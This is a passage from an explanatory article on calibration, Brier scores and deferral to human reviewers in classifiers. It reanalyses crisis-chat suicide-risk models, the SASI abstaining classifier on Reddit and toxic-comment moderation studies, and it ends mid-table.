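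A model can also have a low ECE without being able to tell higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. A model that gave all 1,000 cases a score of 0.094 would have an ECE of zero. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found a milder version of this problem in language models that decide whether to flag harmful content. Of the five models in the main ranking, the one with the lowest ECE missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other.

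The Brier score covers both calibration and the ability to separate cases. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a high-risk case and 0 for any other. A score of 0.9 adds 0.01 if the person is at high risk and 0.81 if not, so lower is better. The Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the scores and the observed shares, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when the observed shares in the bins differ more from the overall rate. Uncertainty here is r(1 − r), where r is the overall share of high-risk cases. It depends only on the test set, not on how uncertain a prediction is for a particular person. If all the scores within a bin are equal, the Brier score in the example is 0.004 − 0.030 + 0.085 = 0.059.

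### What rescaling changes

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks had become less well calibrated even as they made fewer errors, and that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective.

A network with two categories computes a number z, the logit, and turns it into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Platt scaling replaces z with az + b. The developer freezes the network and uses logistic regression to fit a and b to the labels of held-out cases. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, the temperature T, and replaces z with z/T. This moves every score towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from 0.5 if T is below 1. No score crosses 0.5, so temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

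With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. The table applies this to five cases and shows what a service would do with each under the earlier rule of reviewing scores between 0.01 and 0.5.

| Original score | Score with T = 2 | Uncertainty rank, before and after | Action before | Action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
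| 0.005 | 0.066 | 5 | clear | review |
| 0.02 | 0.125 | 4 | review | review |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 2 | review | review |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 1 | flag | flag |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 3 | flag | flag |

Temperature scaling doesn't change the uncertainty ranks, because entropy and distance from 0.5 both depend only on the absolute value of z, and dividing every z by the same positive number keeps those absolute values in the same order. A service that defers the most uncertain 10% of cases will therefore send the same cases to reviewers with or without temperature scaling, and its selective risk will be the same.

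The first row shows why calibration still matters when a service sets its threshold by weighing the consequences of its decisions. The person with an original score of 0.005 falls below the review band before scaling and inside it afterwards. A lower limit of 0.01 on the scaled scores corresponds to about 0.0001 on the original scores. The service could have moved its threshold instead, but it would have had to compare scores with outcomes to know how far.

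Hu tested this on six general-purpose language models, all of which were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any label or the ranking of cases by confidence.

Platt scaling can change the order of cases by uncertainty because the added constant b moves the score that maps to 0.5. With a = 1 and b = −1, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.14 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.77. The second case was further from 0.5 than the first but is now closer. The order by risk stays the same as long as a is positive.

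With three or more categories, even temperature scaling can change the order of cases by uncertainty. Suppose a model gives one case probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and almost 0, and another 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The first case is more uncertain if uncertainty is judged by the highest probability. With T = 2, the highest probabilities become 0.53 and 0.45, so the second case is now more uncertain.

Rabanser writes that such changes are rare in practice and that better deferral requires a method that changes the ranking, such as an ensemble. More elaborate calibration can even make confidence a worse guide to which answers are correct. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites earlier work in which histogram binning consistently had this effect. This method replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, so all cases in a bin become tied.

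### The krisenchat classifier

krisenchat counsels people up to the age of 25 by chat. Thomas and colleagues used 1,348 sessions from November 2021 to April 2022, with users aged 14 to 25, and split them into 1,011 for training and 337 for testing. Three raters labelled the sessions independently using the Columbia scale and then settled their differences by discussion. They grouped the results into three categories: not suicidal, suicidal ideation and advanced suicidal engagement. Suicidal ideation covers the first two steps of the scale. Advanced engagement covers everything from thoughts of a method upwards, including preparations and attempts.

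A pretrained transformer, XLM-RoBERTa, first turns each message into a list of 768 numbers. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network, then processes these lists in order. The classifier's final layers output a probability for each of the three categories.

| Category | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
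| Advanced suicidal engagement | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The average AUC was 0.89 and the accuracy 79%, compared with 0.77 and 61% for a simpler model based on word vectors. The classifier rarely classified a suicidal session as non-suicidal, but it missed 28% of the sessions with advanced engagement, the most serious category. Nearly all of those must have been classified as suicidal ideation, the middle category. If the service moves only people classified as advanced engagement to the front of the queue, the people in these missed sessions would wait with everyone else.

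The test results probably overstate the model's performance. Thomas and colleagues used accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training, so the test wasn't fully independent. They also duplicated randomly chosen test sessions from the smaller categories until all three were the same size, which increased the test set from 337 to 420 sessions. The copies add no information about how the model handles new conversations. Results also varied with the network's random starting weights, as they did for the ensemble members in the dementia study.

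The model's Brier score was 0.10, 44% lower than the word-vector model's 0.18. Giving each category a probability of one third every time would have scored 0.22. The reliability terms were 0.002 for non-suicidal sessions, 0.007 for ideation and 0.008 for advanced engagement. Taking square roots, the model's scores typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 4, 8 and 9 percentage points. The published resolution for ideation, 0.863, must be a misprint, since resolution can't exceed the uncertainty term, which is 0.222. If the correct value is 0.086, the average Brier score across the three categories is 0.09, close to the reported score.

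The calibration curves show that, for both suicidal categories, scores above 0.5 were too low and scores below it were too high. The model was therefore underconfident about these categories, whereas neural networks are usually overconfident. A temperature below 1 would spread these scores out. But the scores for "not suicidal" were too high across the whole range. A lower temperature would raise the highest of them further, so a single temperature is unlikely to fix both problems. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the model needs recalibration before any clinical use.

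Recalibrating on the same test set wouldn't be enough, because a third of its sessions involve advanced engagement. If the real share at a service is 5%, and people in each category write as they did in the sample, the odds of advanced engagement before anyone reads the session are 1:19 rather than 1:2. The odds implied by every score must then be divided by 9.5, so a score of 0.30 that was correct on the balanced sample would mean a real risk of about 4%. A service needs to calibrate on conversations in their natural proportions, or at least correct the scores for the difference.

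### Net benefit

Thomas and colleagues also estimated whether using the classifier would do more good than simple alternatives. Decision curve analysis does this by calculating the net benefit of a model at a range of thresholds:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of high-risk cases the model flags, FP the number of false alarms, N the total number of cases and t the threshold. The service flags every case that scores above t, and t also determines how much a false alarm counts. At a threshold of 0.2, the service accepts up to four false alarms for each high-risk person it finds, so each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct flag.

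Suppose 33 of 100 sessions involve advanced engagement, and at a threshold of 0.2 the model flags 28 of them along with 20 others. Its net benefit is 0.28 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.23, equivalent to finding 23 of these sessions with no false alarms. Flagging all 100 would give 0.33 − 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.16, and flagging none would give zero. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than both.

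For advanced engagement, the krisenchat classifier had a net benefit of 0.20 to 0.25 at thresholds from 0.15 to 0.30, higher than both alternatives. Its advantage over flagging everyone was much larger at the top of that range. A third of the sessions were in this category, so flagging everyone gives a net benefit of about 0.22 at a threshold of 0.15, and the model could add at most 0.03. At 0.30, flagging everyone gives only 0.05, and the model added at least 0.15. For suicidal ideation, the classifier's net benefit was between 0.10 and 0.18 at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

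These thresholds imply that missing someone with advanced engagement is only about 2 to 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 50 times as bad, as in the earlier example, the threshold would be just under 0.02. At that threshold, flagging everyone in this sample has a net benefit of 0.32, and a perfect model could reach only 0.33. So the balanced test set can't show whether the classifier would be useful to a service that weighs misses this heavily.

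The size of the benefit doesn't carry over to other services either, because net benefit can't exceed the share of high-risk cases. If that share is 5%, the most any model can achieve is 0.05. The calculation also relies on the scores being well calibrated, since t is used both as a cut-off on the score and as a probability of high risk. Thomas and colleagues warn that poor calibration may have made the classifier look more useful than it is. They didn't test a rule for deferring uncertain sessions to counsellors.

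### Shout's suicide risk ladder

Cahn's master's thesis at Imperial College London used a dataset of 271,445 Shout conversations. It was submitted in September 2020, when the service had been open to the public for just over a year. Shout has since grown. Mental Health Innovations, the charity that runs it, counted 585,988 conversations with 239,256 people in 2024–2025, and one in three of those people had suicidal thoughts. At that volume, reviewing just the most uncertain 10% would mean reading about 160 conversations a day.

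Shout's volunteers assess suicide risk by checking for four things in order: thoughts of suicide, a plan, the means to carry it out, and a timeframe. If anything suggests that the person may be suicidal, the volunteer asks directly about suicidal thoughts, moves to the next question after each yes, and ticks a box for each item that applies. Someone for whom all four apply may need emergency help. Supervisors worried that volunteers sometimes skipped a question, accepted a vague answer or forgot to tick a box.

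Cahn trained a transformer on finished conversations to predict these boxes and several hundred other labels, such as the texter's age. The AUC was 0.955 for thoughts, 0.978 for a plan, 0.981 for means and 0.985 for a timeframe. Timeframe had the highest AUC but the lowest average precision, which summarizes how many of the flags are correct across all thresholds. This is probably because few conversations get as far as a timeframe, and average precision falls when a category is rare, while the AUC doesn't.

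These figures are much higher than krisenchat's, but the task was easier. The model used the whole conversation, including the volunteer's questions, to predict which boxes that same volunteer ticked. A volunteer who asks when someone plans to act has usually heard yes to the earlier questions. Even a simple model that used only the length and speed of the messages had a correlation of 0.35 with the labels for means. Cahn suggests that high-risk conversations tend to last longer because volunteers escalate them. A model meant to rank people in a queue would have none of this information.

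Cahn asked Shout's experts to reassess 20 conversations, mainly for the timeframe rung, to find out whether the model or the volunteers made more mistakes. The model and the volunteer had agreed in ten of the conversations and disagreed in the other ten. The model matched the expert in 15 of the 20, and the volunteer did in 9. Because the label is yes or no, the expert must have agreed with one of them in every disputed conversation. The totals therefore imply that the expert agreed with the model in 8 of the 10 disputed conversations and rejected the shared answer in 3 of the other 10.

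Cahn concludes that the model is probably better than trained volunteers at assessing risk. The evidence for this is thin:

- If the experts had tossed a coin in the disputed conversations, they would still have favoured one side by 8 to 2 or more about one time in nine.
- Only one expert assessed each conversation, and the experts could see the volunteers' labels, which may have influenced them.
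- Some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. In four conversations the expert had ticked no for means although the texter had described an explicit plan that seemed to imply having them. The experts put some of these discrepancies down to their own mistakes.

The model and the volunteers also disagreed in half of the sampled conversations, which is far more often than in practice. For the means rung, they disagreed in only 5% of conversations. If the same were true for timeframe and the 20 conversations were typical of their kind, the model would match the experts in about 70.5% of all conversations, and the volunteers would match the experts in about 67.5%. On those figures, the larger problem is that the model and the volunteer sometimes make the same mistake, which a rule that compares their answers would never find.

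### Uncertainty as a sign of missing questions

The experts' review suggested another use for uncertainty to Cahn. If a volunteer asks clear questions and follows up on vague answers, the finished conversation should leave little doubt about where the texter is on the ladder. In an example from Shout's training material, the texter answers a question about suicide with "I dunno. Kind of," and the volunteer then asks directly whether they want to end their life. Without that second question, the model's prediction might remain uncertain, and a supervisor could take that uncertainty as a sign that the assessment was incomplete.

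Cahn proposed two measures of uncertainty. One is the standard deviation of ten scores for the same conversation with 10% dropout left on. The other is the distance between 0.5 and a probability calibrated by Platt scaling, where a small distance means high uncertainty. The second seems better for choosing which conversations to send to human reviewers. When an unanswered question leaves the text ambiguous, which is data uncertainty, all ten dropout passes can produce a score of 0.5, and the standard deviation is then zero despite the ambiguity. Calibration matters even if supervisors review a fixed number of conversations, because Platt scaling can change which ones are closest to 0.5.

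Both measures have a weakness that comes from the labels. A volunteer who never asks about a plan will usually leave that box empty. If this happens often in the training data, the model learns to treat conversations without the question like those in which the answer was no. It may then give the conversations without the question a low score with low uncertainty, so the measures are more likely to find vague answers than missing questions.

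The thesis does show that distance from 0.5 can be used to find errors, but only for age, not suicide risk. The model predicted whether a texter was 21 or under with 88.4% accuracy. On the half of the predictions with the most extreme scores, accuracy was 98.2%, so the other half contained about 92% of the errors. Age is an easier case for this method because both answers are common. With a rare label such as timeframe, the most confident half could be highly accurate and still contain most of the missed cases.

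A direct test of the uncertainty measures was under way when Cahn submitted the thesis. Five reviewers were to reassess 100 conversations, 25 each of the model's correct positives, correct negatives, false alarms and misses, judged against the volunteers' labels. They were also to decide whether the volunteer had asked enough, so that Cahn could check how well each measure picked out the unsatisfactory assessments. The results didn't arrive in time for the thesis, and no later report of them has turned up. Cahn and colleagues published a journal article on the Shout models in November 2024. *Can artificial intelligence improve mental health support services?*, Ralton's news report on the article for Imperial, describes accurate predictions of suicide risk but doesn't mention a test of the uncertainty measures.

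## A classifier trained to abstain: suicide risk on Reddit

The uncertainty measures described so far all come from networks trained only to classify, but developers can also train a network to abstain. Sawhney, Neerkaje and Gaur (2022) did this in *A Risk-Averse Mechanism for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* with SASI, a classifier that estimates Reddit users' suicide risk from their posts and defers uncertain cases to mental health experts. The paper's main claim is that SASI abstains on 83% of its incorrect predictions, but its tables imply that the true share is about 24%.

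### From a posting history to a risk level

The data cover 500 people who posted in Reddit forums on mental health, addiction and suicide. Practising psychiatrists sorted these users into five risk levels. Ideation, Behaviour and Attempt come from the Columbia scale. The dataset's creators added two lower levels, Supportive and Indicator, because people also use these forums to help others. Ideation is the largest group, with 34% of users. Behaviour has 15% and Attempt has 9%.

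The psychiatrists' average pairwise agreement was 0.79, which Sawhney and colleagues call acceptable. Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit*, report that the same four psychiatrists reached 0.88 when they rated single posts. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be summing up a long history in one label. Users wrote 18 posts on average, and one wrote 292, whereas someone waiting in a crisis text queue may have sent only a few lines.

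SASI uses BERT to turn each post into a list of 768 numbers. A bidirectional LSTM then processes the posts forwards and backwards in time to combine each one with its context. An attention layer gives every post a weight, so a few revealing posts can outweigh many about other things. The final layers output a probability for each of the five levels and a number, g, for the option to abstain. These six outputs add up to 1.

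### The Gambler's loss

No user in the training data has the label "abstain", so the network has to learn when to use the extra output from the way its training objective rewards it. SASI uses the Gambler's loss, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Deep Gamblers*. They treat classification as a horse race in which the network divides one unit of money among the possible answers and may keep some of it back. For one user, the loss is

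−log(r × p + g)

Here p is the stake on the correct level, g is the amount held back, and r is the reward, the factor by which a winning stake grows. Suppose r is 2 and the network stakes 0.7 on Ideation and holds back 0.3. If Ideation is correct, it ends with 1.7 and a loss of −0.53. If Ideation is wrong, it ends with 0.3 and a loss of 1.20. Holding back everything gives a loss of 0 in both cases.

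With a reward of 2, the network's best strategy is to bet only when one level has a more than 50% chance of being correct. The table shows the best way to divide the money when the remaining probability is spread over several other levels.

| Chance that the most likely level is correct | Stake on that level | Held back (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
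| below 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In this ideal case, g adds no information beyond the probabilities. It rises as the probability of the most likely level falls, so deferring the users with the highest g selects those whose most likely level is least certain. An ordinary classifier with accurate probabilities could select the same users.

A higher reward makes the network more willing to bet. Liu and colleagues prove that the reward must lie between 1 and the number of categories, because the network does best by never betting if the reward is lower and by betting everything if it is higher. With five levels, even a reward inside this range can produce odd deferrals. Suppose r is 3 and a user is equally likely to belong in Ideation or Behaviour. A network that stakes half its money on each ends up with 1.5 times its money whichever is correct, so it has no reason to abstain. If the two levels have a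 45% chance each and the others share the rest, the ideal g is 0.3. For a user with a 70% chance of Ideation and 10% for each of three other levels, the ideal g is 0.45, so a threshold on g would defer this clearer case first.

The loss also penalizes all errors alike. Rating someone at the Attempt level as Supportive increases the loss as much as confusing Supportive with Indicator, provided the stakes are the same. The general form of the horse race allows a different reward for each category, which might make the network more likely to bet on the higher levels, but SASI uses one reward for all five.

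### Choosing the coverage and ordering the queue

The developer sets the threshold after training the network, by sorting users by g and picking the value that defers the desired share. For 85% coverage, that is the value 15% of users reach or exceed. A service could therefore adjust its review rate to the length of the queue without retraining the network. But it would have to set the threshold on past users, so the actual review rate would change if new users wrote differently.

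Deferred users join the high-priority queue because someone with an uncertain prediction may need urgent help, and a delayed response could do serious harm. In Sawhney and colleagues' example, this queue also includes everyone the model classifies as Behaviour or Attempt. Users classified as Ideation or Indicator have moderate priority, and those classified as Supportive have low priority.

This makes deferral safer for the person concerned, but the high-priority queue grows quickly as the model defers more users. The top two levels account for 24% of users in the data. If the model assigned those levels to the same share of the users it decided on, 35% of all users would have high priority at 85% coverage. At 50% coverage, 62% would, and people in real danger would again wait behind many others.

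### What the 83% measures

Sawhney and colleagues ran SASI with ten random seeds and reported the median of each measure. They also tested several earlier models that classified every case. The best of these, SISMO, had an F-score of 0.64.

| Coverage | Graded precision | Graded recall | F-score | Robustness | Fail-Safe Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.48 | – |
| 85% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
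| 50% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Robustness is the share of all users whom the model either classified correctly or deferred. Fail-Safe Rejects is the paper's name for review efficiency, the share of deferred users whom the model would have misclassified. The 83% is this share, but the abstract mistakenly describes it as the share of wrong predictions that SASI deferred.

The difference is large because SASI made so many errors. At full coverage nobody is deferred, so the robustness of 0.48 is simply the accuracy, and the model got 52 of every 100 users wrong. At 85% coverage it deferred 15 of the 100:

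- errors among the deferred users: 0.83 × 15 = 12.5
- share of all errors deferred: 12.5 / 52 = 24%
- errors left with the model: 52 − 12.5 = 39.5

The robustness of 0.61 gives nearly the same result, since it means 39% of users still received a wrong level. Deferring 83% of the errors would have meant deferring at least 43 users. With only 15 deferrals available, even a perfect rule would have caught 29% of the errors.

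| Rule, with 15 of 100 users deferred | Errors deferred | Share of deferred users who were errors | Share of errors deferred | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.8 | 52% | 15% | 44.2 |
| SASI | 12.5 | 83% | 24% | 39.5 |
| Perfect | 15 | 100% | 29% | 37 |

SASI's ranking was good, and reviewers would have spent little time on cases that the model had classified correctly. But a high review efficiency is easier to reach when the classifier is less accurate. Deferring Reddit users at random would have given a review efficiency of 52%, higher than the roughly 46% that the best ensemble achieved on the dementia transcripts, where the classifier made far fewer errors.

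The 83% may also be based on very few people. If the test set held a fifth of the users, as is usual for this dataset, SASI deferred about 15 people in each run, so one person would change the figure by almost 7 percentage points.

For a crisis service, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Graded recall falls when the model rates people too low, and graded precision falls when it rates them too high. At full coverage, the published figures imply that SASI rated about 29 of every 100 users too low and 24 too high. At 85% coverage, 23 to 25 of the original 100 users were still rated too low, so deferral removed only about five of the 29 underestimates.

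Many of these errors would have been harmless, since confusing Indicator with Ideation leaves a person in the same queue. A service would need to know how many people at the Behaviour or Attempt level ended up outside the high-priority queue, but Sawhney and colleagues don't report this.

The results at 50% coverage are less consistent. If 65% of the 50 deferred users were errors, 32.5 of the 52 errors went to reviewers and 19.5 stayed with the model. Robustness should then be about 0.80, but the table lists 0.73. Random deferral would have given 0.74, so by the table's figure SASI chose which users to defer no better than chance. The graded scores suggest a value between the two, around 0.77. Medians taken separately for each column need not come from the same run, which may explain some of the large 7-point gap.

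Robustness can overstate how well a model performs because it counts every deferral as a success, so a model that deferred everyone would score 1. Counting deferrals this way assumes that reviewers are always right and always in time.

### Warnings about confident misses and alarm fatigue

Sawhney and colleagues describe five users to show how SASI behaves. Two were labelled Attempt. The model would have classified them as Ideation and Indicator, with moderate priority, but it deferred both. It also deferred a user it had correctly classified as Behaviour, possibly because of phrases about taking one's life. It confidently classified a fourth user as Indicator when the label was Ideation, but this error did not affect the queue. It correctly classified the fifth, a supportive user.

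Sawhney and colleagues warn, based on the fourth case, that SASI may also confidently give a low score to someone at high risk. They suggest combining the Gambler's loss with ordinal regression, which accounts for the order of the risk levels. This could penalize a large underestimate more than a small one.

Sawhney and colleagues also warn against deferring too many cases. At 50% coverage, moderators would have to review many cases that the model had already classified correctly. This could lead to alarm fatigue, in which health workers receive so many alarms, many of them false, that they stop responding properly. The researchers prefer 85% coverage for this reason. They add that poorly planned interventions can also do harm, for instance by driving users to fringe platforms where help is harder to provide.

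### Later work on the same dataset

Later results suggest that the dataset is hard for other models too. The model published with the dataset had an accuracy of 43% and put 92% of its test predictions in the most frequent category. Squires, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media through Semi-Supervised Deep Label Smoothing*, raised accuracy to 52%.

Squires and colleagues trained a network on the psychiatrists' labels, applied Monte Carlo dropout, and used the resulting probabilities as softer labels for a second round of training. A user could then be labelled mostly Ideation and partly Behaviour. The dataset doesn't record how much the psychiatrists disagreed about each user, so these softer labels reflect the network's uncertainty, which may differ from the psychiatrists'.

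Even so, the models never correctly identified a user at the Attempt level. Under SASI's rules, a classifier with this flaw could give such a user high priority only if it deferred them or placed them at the Behaviour level.

*TrustMH-Bench* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested twelve language models on the dataset, including general-purpose models and models specialized for mental health. GPT-5.1 judged severity best, while the specialized models tended to underestimate the risk.

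The labels also describe people rather than individual messages, which makes the dataset less useful to a service that has to rank incoming texts. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) introduced a set of 516 single posts for this purpose, using the same four level names, from Indicator to Attempt. The best language model tested by prompting reached an F1 score of 0.562, with each level weighted equally.

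OpenAI's moderation system scored only 0.395 on the four levels but 0.860 when separating only the lower two from the upper two. The second score makes the system look better than it is, because 65% of the posts belonged to the upper two levels, so flagging every post would have scored 0.79. Still, a service that needs only a few priority groups may do better to train and test a model on those groups than on finer levels.

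### Better abstention or a better classifier

SASI's results don't show whether learning to abstain helped. Its F-score was already 0.66 with no deferrals, compared with 0.64 for SISMO, and deferring 15% of users added only 0.01. SISMO classified every user, although it could also have deferred its least certain 15%. A fair test would train SASI's network with an ordinary loss, defer the same number of users, choosing those whose highest class probability is lowest, and compare the two versions' errors on the remaining users.

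Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison on images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an ordinary network misclassified 6.79 of every 100 images, and deferring the ten it was least certain about removed 4.19 of those errors. A network trained with the Gambler's loss made 6.12 errors, and deferral removed 4.15. Its advantage came almost entirely from making fewer errors before deferral. On photographs of house numbers, however, the network trained with the Gambler's loss was slightly less accurate before deferral but deferred more of its errors, 2.56 per 100 images against 2.41 for the ordinary network.

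Liu and colleagues believe that their training loss helps the network form a better internal representation of the data, because the network learns more from clear cases and less from doubtful ones. They don't consider the learned abstention score the core of their method. When they ignored that score and instead deferred the handwritten digits for which the same network's highest class probability was lowest, they rejected almost the same images.

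Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for language models in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They compared a model trained to abstain on factual questions with the same model before that training, which withheld answers based on a separate confidence estimate. Both answered the same share of questions. Of the answers withheld, 84.29% would have been wrong with the trained model and 84.64% with the best confidence estimate, so training did not improve the choice of when to abstain. The trained model made fewer errors in the answers it gave because it was better at answering the questions. Training a model only for accuracy and then adding a confidence threshold lowered the error rate by another 1.5 points on average.

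Learned abstention has no clear lead over simpler methods in broader tests either. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods, including the Gambler's loss, ensembles and a plain threshold on the highest probability, on 44 datasets. No method won overall, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The datasets contained images and tables rather than text, but a developer building a crisis classifier has good reason to try the plain threshold first.

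## Limited reviewer time and unfamiliar text: a comment moderation benchmark

A crisis service has a limited number of reviewers on shift, and the people who contact it may write differently from those in its model's training data. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested deferral under both conditions in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. The researchers, from Google and its online-abuse unit Jigsaw, worked on toxic comments, which are abusive enough to break a site's rules. They found that the order in which reviewers saw the comments often mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty. The better order depended on how many comments the reviewers could check and on how the model and reviewers' combined errors were counted.

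### Training on Wikipedia, moderating news sites

The classifiers were versions of BERT trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The Wikipedia collection has 223,549 comments from 2004 to 2015, and 9.6% of them are toxic. Kivlichan and colleagues tested the classifiers on other comments from the same source, and then on reader comments posted on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. The news collection has 1,999,514 comments, of which 50,350 (2.5%) are toxic. The news comments cover different topics and contain more new words and disguised spellings.

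For each test, a program ranked all the comments and sent a fixed share of them, from 0.1% to 20%, to a simulated reviewer who was always right. The model's decision stood for the rest. A live service can't rank messages that haven't arrived yet, so it would have to rank the current queue or set a threshold using past messages, as in the Reddit study.

### Team accuracy and review efficiency

Team accuracy is the share of comments that end up with the right decision, whether from the model or the reviewer. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, a comment can end up right in two ways: the model was right about it, or the model was wrong and the reviewer saw it. So

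team accuracy = P(model right) + P(model wrong and comment reviewed)

The second term is the review rate multiplied by the share of reviewed comments that the model got wrong, which is the review efficiency. This gives

team accuracy = model accuracy + review rate × review efficiency

Suppose a model with 92% accuracy handles 10,000 messages and makes 800 errors. Reviewers check 5% of the messages, or 500. The review efficiency is 40%, so they correct 200 errors and 600 remain. Team accuracy is 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94. Selective risk on the 9,500 unreviewed messages is 600 / 9,500, or 6.3%.

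The formula also implies that checking 1% of messages raises accuracy by at most one percentage point, however well the model chooses them. With 800 errors and 2,000 reviews, efficiency can't exceed 40%, because at most 800 of the reviews can find an error. Efficiency figures are therefore hard to compare across different review rates or error rates.

Useful gains can require a lot of human review. In *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022), which also assumed perfect moderators, people had to check about a quarter of the texts to reach the best F1 score. At Shout's volume, reviewing the same share would mean checking about 400 conversations a day.

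### Review by uncertainty or by severity

Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing comments for review. Review by severity, which was already common, starts with the comments that have the highest toxicity score p. This score is the probability that a comment is toxic, not how toxic it is. Review by uncertainty starts with the comments that have the highest p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and 0.09 for a score of 0.1 or 0.9. This ranks comments by how close their scores are to 0.5, as Chow's rule does when all errors are equally serious.

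The main measure of the whole system was an AUC in which the reviewer's answers replaced the model's for every reviewed comment. By this measure, choosing comments for review by uncertainty did better than choosing them by severity at every reviewer capacity and on both sets of comments. On the Wikipedia comments, switching from severity to uncertainty helped more than any change of model. The gain was only about 0.01, but the plain model already had an AUC of 0.97 there. Comments with the highest scores are usually toxic, so a reviewer who starts with them spends much of the time confirming the model's correct answers.

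Once reviewers could check more comments, choosing them by severity gave higher team accuracy than choosing them by uncertainty. With ordinary training, severity overtook uncertainty at a review rate of roughly 10% to 15% on the Wikipedia comments, but at only 2% to 5% on the news comments. For any one model, severity must overtake uncertainty on review efficiency at the same rate, because review efficiency is the only part of team accuracy that depends on the order of review.

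The dataset counts help explain why the crossover came sooner on the news comments. Of every 10,000 news comments, 252 were toxic, and the plain model made 372 errors. If m of those errors were missed toxic comments, the model correctly flagged 252 − m comments and wrongly flagged 372 − m. Whatever the value of m, false alarms outnumbered correct flags by 120 and made up at least about 60% of all flags. On the Wikipedia comments, with 957 toxic comments and 769 errors per 10,000, correct flags outnumbered false alarms by 188. A reviewer working down from the top of the list would find far more errors per flagged comment on the news sites.

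Review by severity finds only false alarms until the reviewer has checked every flagged comment, because missed toxic comments score below the 0.5 cut-off. The model flagged at most 624 of every 10,000 news comments. A team that could review 6% of comments might therefore correct nearly every false alarm and still find no missed toxic comments.

### Choosing cases when misses cost more

Like selective risk, team accuracy counts a missed emergency and a false alarm as one error each. Suppose the 800 errors in the earlier example consist of 60 missed high-risk cases and 740 false alarms. One review order corrects 200 false alarms, while another corrects 170 false alarms and 30 missed cases. Both give a team accuracy of 94%. If a miss is weighted 50 and a false alarm 1, the remaining errors have a weighted total of 3,540 under the first order and 2,070 under the second.

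The table applies these costs to five cases. The model flags cases that score above 0.5. The last column ranks the cases by their expected cost if nobody reviews them.

| Score | Model's action | Expected cost without review | Order by severity | Order by uncertainty | Order by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | flag | 0.03 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | flag | 0.20 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.55 | flag | 0.45 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
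| 0.30 | clear | 15 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.04 | clear | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Neither tested rule comes close to ranking cases by expected loss. Any cleared case with a score above 0.01 has a higher expected loss than any flagged case, so reviewers should start just below the cut-off and work down. This order also suits crisis services, where a flagged person moves to the front of the queue and soon talks to a counsellor, who will notice a false alarm anyway. Having someone else review flagged cases mostly repeats the counsellor's work.

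Changing the cut-off may help even more than changing the order of review. If the service flagged every case above 0.02, roughly where these costs balance, the cases at 0.30 and 0.04 would have a combined expected cost of 1.66 instead of 17, without any review. However, more people would be flagged, so this works only if counsellors can reach them quickly.

Kivlichan and colleagues note that review by severity reduces false alarms but may leave more misses, while review by uncertainty reduces both more evenly. They suggest reviewing a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain comments on sites where only a moderator may remove a comment. This mixture wouldn't be enough for a crisis service, because it could leave out someone with a score of 0.04.

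Commercial moderation has very different costs from a crisis service. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to estimate whether a language model's moderation decision is correct, and sent the doubtful decisions to people. They valued an undetected error by the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, whereas in the crisis example it cost 1% as much as a miss. They also gave missed harmful content and wrongly flagged content the same cost, so a crisis service couldn't reuse their threshold.

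Other researchers have looked for review scores that use more than a probability. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had one language model judge each post from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression, and compared the verdicts and the reasons given for them. Using verdicts and reasons together predicted which posts human annotators disagreed about better (AUC 0.72) than using the split in verdicts alone (0.66). This could help a site find contested posts, but it wouldn't necessarily find the model's errors, since all the annotators might agree that a message is an emergency while the model clears it from every perspective.

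### What happened on the news comments

The plain model had higher accuracy on the news sites than on Wikipedia, even though it was much worse there at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

| Plain BERT model | Wikipedia comments | News comments |
|---|---|---|
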